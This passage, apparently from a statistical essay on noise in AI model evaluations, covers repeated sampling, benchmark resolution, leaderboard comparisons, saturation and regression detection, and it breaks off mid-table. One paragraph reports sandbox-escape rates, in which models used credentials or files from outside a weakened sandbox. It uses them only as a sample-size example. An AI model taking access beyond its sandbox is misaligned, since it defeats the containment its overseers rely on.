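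Prediction noise exceeds data noise by a wider margin when the models are closely related. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that involve fixing problems in real software. For checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, Wang puts the data noise at about a sixth of the prediction noise. The project's website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), lists a total standard error of 1.9 points for the gap between two such models, with a data component of only 0.22. At 80% power, the smallest gap a single pass could detect is about 5.3 points, which unlimited repeats would reduce to 0.6.

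In one of Wang's examples, two training runs on SWE-bench Verified started from the same checkpoint, and the second appeared to do better throughout. With one answer per task, a paired comparison gave a z-score of 1.7, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. Averaging the answers from five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5. The formula predicts nearly the same improvement, a factor of about 2.1.

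The total noise was easy to predict despite the different mixtures. When each model answers once, the variance of the difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy, as it would be if their answers had a correlation of 0.5. A reader can therefore make a rough estimate of the error of a gap from the scores alone, without the correlations that Miller asked researchers to publish. The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models score near chance, and all the evidence for it comes from tests with right-or-wrong marking.

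Wang explains the rule by assuming that the probabilities pᵢ follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which puts most questions near 0% or 100% and some in between. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is then p(1 − p)/2 for one model, and the sum for two models is p(1 − p). On this account, even two runs of one model have a correlation of only about 0.5. A correlation of 0.9 between two versions of a model is therefore realistic only if their answers hardly vary from run to run, or if the evaluator averages many runs.

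Many evaluators try to reduce prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. This is probably because, at the lower temperature, a model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly starts to give the same answer every time, whether right or wrong. The score becomes more repeatable but doesn't predict performance on new questions any better, and averaging repeated runs can no longer remove the noise.

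Agents work through a task in many steps, and their scores vary considerably between runs even at temperature zero. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs from three models on SWE-bench Verified. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was still above 1.5 points at temperature zero. They warn that published improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

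### What repeated answers can achieve

On a test like MATH500, where the prediction noise is twice the data noise, σ_pred² is 4σ_data² and the total variance for a single answer is 5σ_data². With four answers per question, the variance falls to (1 + 4/4)σ_data² = 2σ_data², and the standard error falls to √(2/5) ≈ 0.63 of its single-answer size, a cut of about 37%. With unlimited answers, only σ_data² remains and the standard error is √(1/5) ≈ 0.45 of its single-answer size, so repeated answers can cut it by at most about 55%.

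The table applies this to two models that score about 80% on 500 questions and have a σ_D of 0.4. The last column shows the result for the same number of answers if each were to a different question.

| Answers per question | Standard error, relative to one answer | Minimum detectable difference | The same answers, all to new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 77% | 3.9 | 3.5 |
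| 4 | 63% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 50% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 45% | 2.2 | – |

Sampling sixteen answers to each of 500 questions resolves the same gap as sampling one answer to each of 2,000. It takes four times as much computing but avoids the need to write 1,500 more questions. On HumanEval, which has a fixed set of 164 problems, Wang estimates that two models need to be about 8 points apart for a significant paired result when each answers every problem once. Averaging many answers per problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

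Averaging measures how often a single answer is right, which may not be what a user cares about. Wang gives the example of one model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another with a 90% chance. If users ask each model many times and take the most common answer, both will score nearly 100%. Wang also compares a model that has a 10% chance of solving each problem with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second has a much higher average. But if a computer can check the answers, as it can with formal proofs, the first model will eventually solve every problem, while the second will stay at 50%.

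If one model is slightly better on every question, enough repeats will also make the difference statistically significant, however trivial it is. The evaluator still has to decide how large a gap is worth detecting.

### Repeats or new questions

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found much smaller gains from repeated runs. They gave 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode to 16 models, with two prompts and five runs for each. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval of the score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so most repeats changed nothing.

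These results are compatible with Wang's. Zhou and colleagues calculated the limit for one model's score, which includes all the data noise from the mix of easy and hard problems. In a paired comparison most of that noise cancels, so prediction noise makes up a larger share of the remainder. They also used a temperature of 0.3, where prediction noise tends to be lower, and they leave open whether their result holds at higher temperatures.

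Their paper derives the best number of repeats for a given budget. Suppose that a new question costs c_q to write and check, and one round of answers to it costs c_a. A budget of B then pays for N = B/(c_q + K c_a) questions. Putting this N into the formula for the standard error and minimising over K gives

K = (σ_pred/σ_data) × √(c_q/c_a)

For the LeetCode problems, σ_pred/σ_data was about 0.53. If a new problem costs as much as 100 rounds of answers, the best number of runs, K, is about 5. In a paired comparison with a ratio of 2, it would be 20. K does not need to be exact. On the LeetCode data, using 5 runs when 16 would be best widens the interval by only 1.3%.

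When a benchmark has many questions, repeating them is an inefficient use of model calls. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to use a fixed number of calls to estimate a model's score on MMLU, which has thousands of questions. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the calls for new questions first and then for different wordings of the prompt.

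An evaluator can also repeat only the questions that need it. *Position* (2025) recommends Neyman allocation, a method from survey statistics that sets the number of answers to each question in proportion to the standard deviation of the model's results on it. A question the model always gets right needs no repeats, and one it gets right half the time needs the most. The evaluator doesn't know these standard deviations in advance, so has to use some of the answers in a first round to estimate them.

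Repeats have a further use when the claim concerns a fixed list of tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, considered a plan to run 880 coding tasks five times each, 4,400 runs in all, with a budget for only 1,100. Running each task once might give exactly the right average, but the evaluator could not know that without evidence of whether the other four runs agree. They ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the paired runs rarely disagree, a narrower interval is justified. In 15 of 16 model configurations, the interval was narrower on average than one from 1,100 runs picked at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The interval is for the average of those 4,400 runs and excludes the data noise that a claim about new tasks would have to include.

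### Signal as well as noise

A benchmark can also resolve more if it spreads the models farther apart. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied this for developers who train small models on several datasets and use the best dataset for a large model. The method works only if the small models rank the datasets in the same order as large ones would. The paper calls the share of dataset pairs with matching order the "decision accuracy", which would be 50% for coin tosses. It defines

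signal = (highest score − lowest score)/average score, across models of similar training cost

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints/average score

Across benchmarks, neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79. Heineman and colleagues then changed the benchmarks to raise this ratio. Keeping only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, even though the test became much shorter. Keeping 6 topics of a computer-generated benchmark raised it by 5 points. Averaging each model's score over its final checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging requires more runs of the test, but no new questions or training.

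Adding questions helped less than the sampling formula might suggest. Most of the benchmarks improved with more questions up to about 1,000, and some hardly improved after that. A 1,000-question sample of ARC Easy, a science test, gave higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU. Some of the variation between checkpoints probably shifts many answers in the same direction at once, which extra questions cannot average out.

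The signal-to-noise ratio is a good guide for choosing a benchmark for this kind of work, but it cannot replace a minimum detectable difference. Its signal is the distance between the best and worst models, which is of little use for judging the gap between two models in the middle. Its noise excludes variation from the choice of questions, because every checkpoint answers the same ones.

### Scoring by probability

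Right-or-wrong marking discards information, since it can mark two models wrong on a question even if one gave the correct answer a probability of 49% and the other gave it 1%. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can score them directly. Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte, where a lower figure is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes.

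This was the most effective of their changes. It improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks when results from models with 150 million parameters were used to predict the ranking of models with about a billion. The table gives some of the results.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual scoring | With bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual scoring | With bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
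| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

The gain was largest on tasks where small models all score close to zero. Even there, the probabilities still show which model is nearer to a solution. The gain was 3 points on MMLU, which already worked well.

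However, the new score measures something different. A model can assign a high probability to the reference answer without being able to produce it, or solve a problem in words that differ from the reference. Heineman and colleagues also used smaller models to predict a larger model's results. Bits per byte reduced the prediction error on 73% of the benchmarks but raised it from 3.5% to 18.6% on the trivia test Jeopardy. The evidence comes from models in early development. For a finished model that reasons at length before it answers, the probability of a short reference text is likely a much poorer guide to ability, and companies that sell access to their models often withhold the probabilities.

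Madaan and colleagues had also recommended probability scores, but on weaker grounds. They divided a model's average score by its standard deviation across the ten seeds and called the result a signal-to-noise ratio. Probability scoring raised this ratio from 52 to 348 on MMLU. But their models were guessing on MMLU, getting about 26% of the four-choice questions right, so there was almost no ability to measure. By this definition, a score that is nearly the same for every model has a high ratio even though it cannot distinguish between them.

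Their change to the format of MMLU has better support. They compared the probabilities of the options' full text instead of asking for the letter of an option. The same small models then scored 37% instead of 26%, and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points. The new format suits only early training. Llama 3 70B, a fully trained model, scored 78.7% in the usual format and 60.6% in the new one.

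### Choosing and weighting questions

Some questions separate strong models from weak ones better than others. Test designers measure this by a question's discrimination, the correlation between answering it correctly and scoring well overall. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, has no discrimination.

Removing such questions makes a test cheaper to run but no more sensitive. Models A and B, compared above with McNemar's test, differed on 160 of 1,000 questions. If the evaluator could delete the other 840, the gap would grow from 3 points to almost 19, but McNemar's statistic would still be 2.37. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that carefully chosen subsets widen the gaps between models and largely preserve their order. However, a wider gap on fewer questions is not necessarily better evidence. The test gains power only if the evaluator spends the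 savings on more questions on which the models differ.

Those questions are hard to identify in advance. Madaan and colleagues calculated each question's discrimination from weaker models and compared it with the value from the 14 strongest of their 70 models. The two often disagreed. Some questions that no weak model could answer were informative for strong models, while others had become too easy for them. Dropping the least discriminating questions reduced the standard error slightly and shifted the models' scores.

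Very short tests lose much more. Item response theory, a method from school and university testing, estimates each test-taker's ability, each question's difficulty, and how well each question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The tinyBenchmarks project used it to choose 100 questions to represent a whole benchmark. Madaan and colleagues found that these subsets estimated average scores fairly well but compared models badly. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 points to more than 2. In the worst case, about 12% of the comparisons among their 70 models reversed the full test's order, and reversals were more common among the better models.

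Later methods predict full scores more accurately. In *MetaEval*, Wang, Wu and colleagues used the answers of about 170 models to estimate each question's discrimination, then chose 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, or 2.5% of the test. These predicted other models' full scores with an average error of 1.2 points, compared with about 2 points for 300 random questions. Random selection would need roughly three times as many questions to match that accuracy. If the errors for two models are independent, the predicted gap between them is off by about 1.7 points on average, which is too much to resolve the gap of about one point that the full MMLU-Pro can.

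Choosing test questions at random works better than one might expect. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) used item response theory to pick the most informative questions and found no reliable advantage over random selection at any test length it tried, although the full ranking was easy to recover. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a method close to random selection had the lowest overall error against 15 alternatives on 12 benchmarks. Relying on a single random draw is still risky. *HoloCosm* (2026) points out that evaluators usually reuse one subset for every model, so an unlucky draw affects all later comparisons.

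Wang advises evaluators to deal with prediction noise before they judge individual questions. If each model has answered only once, a few lucky answers may make a question look uninformative or even seem to favour weaker models.

An evaluator can keep every question and give the more discriminating ones greater weight. When *MetaEval* did this, the order of the top ten models changed on all five benchmarks it studied, and on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, two models moved by five places. The new order is not necessarily more accurate, because unequal weights make the score depend more heavily on fewer questions, which increases the noise. If half of 1,000 equally noisy questions count three times as much as the rest, the result is as noisy as a plain average of 800. That weighting improves the test only if it widens the true gap between the models by more than about 12%.

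## 2026: what current benchmarks can separate

An evaluator can also apply these formulas to rankings that already exist, to see which gaps the test was long enough to support. Kotawala did this in May 2026 for two public leaderboards of open models. For each pair of models he calculated the resolution ratio mentioned earlier:

q = N/N*

Here N is the actual number of questions, and N* is the number needed to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power. He counts a pair as resolved if q is at least 1.

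The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard supplied 40 comparisons, every pairing of five small models on four tests. Eleven were unresolved, made up of all seven pairs within 2 points of each other and four of the 10 pairs between 2 and 5 points apart. Every wider gap was resolved. The closest pair, on the 1,267-question Winogrande test, differed on 241 questions, with one model right on 121 of them and the other on 120. Resolving a gap that small would take about 2.4 million questions.

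On the leaderboard's second version, he compared adjacent models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro. Even with 12,032 questions, four of the nine pairs were unresolved. The table shows five of the nine pairs.

| Ranks | Gap in points | Questions on which they differ | Questions needed (N*) | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 364 | 1,697 | 7.1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 52 | 34,092 | 0.35 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 3,134 | 5,787 | 2.1 |
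| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 2,888 | 2,727,127 | 0.004 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 1,471 | 13,086 | 0.92 |

The gap between ranks 1 and 2 is smaller than the gap between ranks 5 and 6, yet it takes less than a third as many questions to detect. The top two are versions of one model, calme, and their answers rarely differ, so the difference between their scores is less noisy. By the formula, the minimum detectable difference on MMLU-Pro is 0.17 points for ranks 3 and 4 but 1.3 points for ranks 5 and 6. Any single figure for the benchmark's resolution would therefore be far off for at least one of these pairs.

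All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Kotawala also tested four newer ones, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. The test did not resolve one of the three neighbouring pairs, whose scores were 2.8 points apart. He dropped every question on which any model's run failed, and the 1,350 that remained may not be typical of the ones he dropped.

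### Grouping by subject

Kotawala next grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by their 14 subjects. If one model's lead comes mostly from a few subjects, the questions within a subject partly repeat the same evidence. The number needed then rises by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of questions per subject, about 859, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the differences between the two models are within a subject. Because m is so large, even a weak correlation matters. For ranks 4 and 5, which are 6.6 points apart, an ICC of only 0.036 raises N* from 433 to 13,621. Ranks 5 and 6 also become unresolved, bringing the total to 6 of 9 pairs.

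When he left out each of the 14 subjects in turn, the count stayed at 6 in eleven cases and fell to 5 in three, so no single subject accounts for it. The count of 6 applies only to claims about new subjects. For claims about more questions in the same 14 subjects, the count is still 4. Grouping the questions by difficulty instead left all nine pairs unresolved, but this probably means little, because any similar test would also mix easy and hard questions.

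### Does q add anything to a p-value?

For a single pair of models, q adds no information beyond the p-value, because q = (z/2.80)², where z is the test statistic. Requiring q ≥ 1 is the same as requiring a p-value of about 0.005 or less. The models ranked 8 and 9 on MMLU-Pro narrowly miss this threshold, with a p-value of 0.007.

In the HellaSwag comparison discussed earlier (p = 0.049), Gemma-7B won 295 of the questions on which the two models differed, and Llama-3-8B won 249. If one of Gemma-7B's wins had gone to Llama-3-8B instead, the p-value would have been 0.059. The exact version of McNemar's test gives 0.054 on the real data. A reader who sees only "p < 0.05" would not guess how fragile the result is, so a q of one half is the more useful warning here.

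Kotawala argues that q is easier to interpret than a p-value and combines more naturally with the corrections a whole leaderboard needs, because each correction multiplies N*. Benchmark designers have good reason to use q, since a value of 0.5 means the test is half as long as it should be for the gap in question.

However, the ratio is uncertain for close pairs, because N* depends on the square of the gap, which the test measures imprecisely. When Kotawala resampled the questions for the seven closest pairs on the first leaderboard, only four remained clearly unresolved, and the other three could have been either resolved or unresolved.

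### Many pairs and many looks

A table of ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten models are equally good and someone tests every pair at the 5% level, 2.25 pairs will appear to differ on average, and at least one pair will appear to differ about 63% of the time. A reader who looks for the largest gap in the table will therefore often find a false one.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. For 40 comparisons, 5% becomes 0.125%, and the threshold of 1.96 standard errors rises to 3.23. The number of questions needed grows by a factor of

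(3.23 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)² = 2.11

With this correction, the number of unresolved pairs on the first leaderboard rises from 11 to 14 of 40. The factor increases slowly as a leaderboard grows, and is still only about 3.5 for 100 models and 4,950 pairs. Not every claim needs the correction. A buyer who chose two models before looking at the scores is making one comparison, however many other models are in the table.

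Checking results repeatedly creates a similar problem. If an evaluator tests for a difference between two equally capable models after each of ten equal-sized batches of questions, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Public leaderboards encourage this because they change whenever someone adds a model and people can look at them at any time.

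Kotawala uses a method that remains valid however often the evaluator checks the results. It works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets on which model will win each question on which they differ, spreading the money over many possible win rates. If the models are equal, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every question and declare a difference once the stake reaches 20. In his simulations the false-alarm rate was 3.5% to 4.3%. On a test as long as MMLU-Pro, the method needs 2.15 times as many questions as a single test at a fixed length.

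Under this rule, ranks 5 and 6 become a fifth unresolved pair, because 5,787 × 2.15 is about 12,440, slightly more than the 12,032 available. A Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs, with a factor of 2.14, would have the same effect, although the paper says only that the four existing verdicts stand. Kotawala also writes that the results for this pair fail to cross the betting threshold, which seems to be a mistake, because with 1,680 wins against 1,454, the stake in his formula grows to about 80. The test is slightly too short to have 80% power to detect a gap of this size, but it did detect this one.

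### Freelance projects, forecasts and sandboxes

The same arithmetic gives very different verdicts on three results from late 2026.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Ten are public, and the other 230 are kept private for scoring. Human graders compare an AI's work on each project with the original professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

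Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 230 projects, that is 95 successes against about 48. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the gap is 4.2 points, so Fable's lead is nearly five standard errors. The minimum detectable difference is about 12 points, and pairing the results project by project might reduce it to 8 or 9. The test is therefore long enough to detect a 20-point lead, but it can't rank the two models at 21%, either of which could be several points better than the other.

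The index had even less resolution at its launch in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of 230. The 95% Wilson interval for that result is 1.2% to 5.6%. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added a second measure, in which graders see two AIs' attempts at the same project and choose the one that is closer to success. This comparison gives information even when both attempts fail.

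Graders reportedly agreed more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is weaker evidence of reliable grading when pass rates are near zero. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would fail nearly everything.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, with a p-value of 0.935. These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points. The 95% interval for the professionals' true lead runs from −6.0 to +6.5 points, and the minimum detectable difference is about 9 points.

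It is fair to call this a tie if that means the contest could not show which team was better. The teams may still have differed in ability, because a 5-point lead for either side would usually have gone undetected. Detecting a true lead of 0.26 points would take about 1,200 times as many questions. The professionals answered 99 questions in the spring 2026 round, so a contest of that size would need more than 100,000.

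According to Wilson, the professionals' earlier leads of 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 17.7 in the first quarter of 2025 and 20.0 in the second were all statistically significant. Their lead of 8.9 points in the last quarter of 2024 was not, although it would have been with the standard error of summer 2026. The contest's resolution evidently varies by season, so readers cannot apply one season's margin of error to another. The bots trailed by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer, but this apparent gain has a p-value of 0.784 and is no evidence of further progress.

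The third result concerns unsafe behaviour, specifically whether a model stays inside its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Kovacs (2026) describes the tests in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rates. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

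For two models tested on separate scenarios, the number needed for each is

N = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Separating 3.1% from 3.3% takes 7.85 × 0.062/0.002², or about 120,000 scenarios per model, while separating either from 39% takes about 20. Almost any test would therefore show the large improvement over Mythos 5, but the order of the two safer models is not meaningful unless the test was very large.

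The figure that matters for safety probably lies between these extremes. An evaluator may not care whether a rate is 3.1% or 3.3% but would want to know if the next model's rate had doubled to 6.2%. Detecting that doubling takes about 720 scenarios per model, which is realistic.

### Near the ceiling

A nearly solved test resolves smaller gaps in points than a hard one, because the noise in a score shrinks as the score approaches 100%. But a point near the ceiling represents more ability than a point in the middle, so the nearly solved test does not necessarily resolve smaller gaps in ability.

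Test designers often measure ability on a logistic scale, on which a model that answers a proportion p of the questions correctly has

ability = ln(p/(1 − p))

Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 on the log-odds scale, and going from 97% to 98% adds almost the same amount, because both raise the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about half. A small ability gain of Δ raises a score of p by about p(1 − p)Δ. When p is close to 1, p(1 − p) is tiny, so the score hardly moves.

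Take two models whose answers have a correlation of 0.5, so that σ_D is √(p(1 − p)). Their minimum detectable difference in points is 2.80 √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p(1 − p) converts it to ability:

minimum detectable difference in ability = 2.80/√(N p(1 − p))

The table applies both formulas to a test of 1,000 questions. The last column shows how many times longer the test must be than at 50% to resolve the same difference in ability.

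| Average score | Detectable gap in points | Detectable gap in ability | Relative length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.30 | 2.8 |
| 97% | 1.5 | 0.52 | 8.6 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 0.89 | 25 |

At a baseline score of 50%, the test can detect a model that improves the odds of a right answer by about a fifth. At 97%, the odds have to improve by about two-thirds. On a real benchmark, the improvement needed at the higher scores is larger than these figures, because the questions differ in difficulty. When scores are high, most questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and only the few hard ones can distinguish the models.

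Whether this loss matters depends on how the result will be used. If each error costs a company the same amount, cutting the error rate from 3% to 2% saves as much as cutting it from 50% to 49%, and percentage points are the right unit. The logistic scale suits someone who wants to know whether one model is generally more capable and would do better on harder work.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined how common the problem is. They studied 60 text benchmarks, most of which they found in developers' reports from January 2022 to November 2025. For each one they took the scores of the top five models and calculated

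saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth score)/standard error of that gap

The index is 1 when the top five scores are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out. It was at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for a high value, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14 of those 29.

Many of these benchmarks can probably still separate the first model from the fifth. Akhtar and colleagues didn't want very long tests to dominate the results, so they calculated the standard error with √n instead of the number of questions, n, which makes it 5.6 times as large on a test of 1,000 questions. If the best models score around 90% on such a test, the index reaches 0.7 once the top five lie within about 4.5 points, even though an ordinary unpaired comparison has a minimum detectable difference of 3.8 points. When they used n itself, the benchmarks' order changed little, but only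 18% stayed in the same one of the paper's five categories. The "nearly half" figure therefore depends on the formula as much as on the benchmarks.

The saturation index also doesn't account for how far the top scores are from the highest attainable score. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as clustering near that maximum and call clustering elsewhere stagnation. But they use the best score so far as the maximum, so the index rises whenever the top models cluster, at any level. In October 2025, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%, that benchmark's saturation index would have been at least 0.68, whatever the fifth agent scored. A year later, the best score was 41.3%.

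Of the 14 properties studied, a benchmark's age and length were the most consistent predictors of saturation. 43% of benchmarks up to two years old had a high index, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not significant on its own. The effect of length is partly built into the index, since a longer test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index.

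More surprisingly, the paper concluded that keeping test questions private does not delay saturation. This conclusion is too strong, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. With about half of the benchmarks saturated, comparing 4 with 56 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if their saturation rates differ by about 70 percentage points.

Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of the same age. The paper's examples include ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but this one quickly became outdated. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the test's second version, according to ARC Prize.

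One way around a ceiling is to measure something that has none within reach. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, consider pretraining loss, the measure of text prediction that Kaplan discussed as a basis for limits on capability. They calculate how many tokens of text (words or parts of words) an ideal observer would need to decide which of two models predicts better. With a 5% chance of error, the expected number is

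N = 2.65/ΔL

where ΔL is the difference in loss, in natural-logarithm units per token. A difference of 0.001 would take only 2,650 tokens, roughly four pages.

This is far too optimistic for real models. The formula's error rate is guaranteed only if one of the two models describes the text perfectly, so that the noise shrinks along with the gap. If both are imperfect in different ways, the noise stays about the same as the gap closes, and the number of tokens needed grows as 1/ΔL², just as the number of questions does. If the difference between the models' predictions has a standard deviation of 0.5 from token to token, detecting an average difference of 0.001 with 80% power takes about 2 million tokens, and more if neighbouring tokens have correlated errors. Text is plentiful, so a developer could still run this comparison much more easily than a test with thousands of new questions.

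Gundlach and colleagues also predict that such comparisons will get harder. In their model, extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so the loss gap between the best models and cheap ones widens and then closes. They expect new training methods to complicate this forecast, since models no longer learn only by imitating a fixed body of human text.

### Small regressions

The hardest comparisons are between two versions of what should be the same model, such as a compressed copy and its original, or today's service and last week's. The evaluator is usually looking for a regression, an unintended loss of quality.

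The smallest regression a test can detect depends on how often the two versions of the model disagree. Suppose a change lowers a model's score by exactly 1 point. If it breaks 1% of the answers and fixes none, about 780 questions are enough to detect the loss with 80% power. But Singh's comparisons showed that compressed models also gain some answers. If the change breaks 3% of the answers and fixes 2%, the loss is the same but the evaluator needs about 3,900 questions. If the model scores 80% and generates its answers partly at random, that randomness alone may make the two versions disagree on 16% of the questions, which raises the number needed to about 12,600.

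Switching off randomness, or averaging many runs of each version, helps a regression test more than it helps most other comparisons. In the best case, where answers are repeatable and the new version corrects none of the old one's mistakes, an average of eight newly broken answers is enough to detect a regression, however long the test is. On MMLU-Pro, that would be a loss of less than 0.1 points.

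A company that serves a model to millions of people can't always arrange such a clean comparison. In September 2025 Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about faults that had degraded Claude's answers during August and early September without any change to the model itself. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% during the worst hour, on 31 August. Users complained, but Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly, the company said, because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

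The drop in accuracy may also have been too small for an evaluation to detect. If misrouted requests were 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, the average score at the beginning of August would have fallen by 0.16 points (0.8% of 20). Detecting that would take about 490,000 questions for a model that scores about 80% and answers each question once. In the worst hour, the drop would have been 3.2 points. About 1,200 questions could detect that, but only if someone had run them during that hour and through the same servers as the users.

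The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so a few users had much worse service while most noticed nothing. A test whose requests all went to healthy servers would have missed the fault, however many questions it included.

Another of the three faults was easier to recognise because it occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A model without the fault almost never does this, so even a few cases stand out. If the fault affected one answer in 10,000, checking 30,000 answers for stray characters would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. The effect on an average score would be far too small for any benchmark to detect.

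## Errors that more questions do not remove

Every formula so far divides the noise by the number of questions, which is valid only for errors that vary by chance from question to question. If these were the only errors, a long enough test could resolve any gap, but a systematic error affects the whole test in the same way. If a time limit cuts off one model more often than another, it lowers that model's score by as many percentage points on 100,000 questions as on 100.

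The measured gap between two models then has three parts:

measured gap = true gap + systematic error + chance error

An evaluator who knew the systematic error would subtract it. Otherwise, it is like one random draw for the entire comparison. Write τ for its standard deviation, which is its typical size across the test conditions that the evaluator might reasonably have chosen. Averaging over N questions divides the chance variance by N but leaves τ² unchanged, so

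minimum detectable difference = 2.80 √(σ_D²/N + τ²)

The table gives the result in percentage points for the pair of models used earlier, with σ_D = 0.4.

| Questions | τ = 0 | τ = 1 point | τ = 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 12,032 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.8 | 8.4 |

An error τ of 1 point hardly matters on a 100-question test, but a test with that error cannot reliably detect a gap under 2.8 points, however many questions it has. Sampling error equals τ at N = σ_D²/τ², which is 1,600 questions here. Beyond that, more questions improve resolution only slightly, as does a larger telescope aperture in unsteady air.

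Ignoring τ does more harm on long tests. Suppose two models are equally good, τ is 1 point, and the evaluator allows only for chance error. The false-alarm rate is about 12% with 1,000 questions and 50% with 12,032, instead of the intended 5%. More questions reduce chance error but not systematic error, so the evaluator more often mistakes systematic error for a difference between the models.

Only errors that affect the two models differently enter τ. If a strict marking program takes 5 points from both, the gap stays the same. If each score has a systematic error of typical size s, and the two errors have a correlation of r, then

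τ² = 2s²(1 − r)

With s = 3 points, τ is 4.2 points if the errors are unrelated and 1.3 points if their correlation is 0.9.

### The harness

A harness is everything around a model during a test, including the software, prompts, tools and limits. Its effect is unusually clear on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The "provider adapter" uses context-management features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

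Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores from December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
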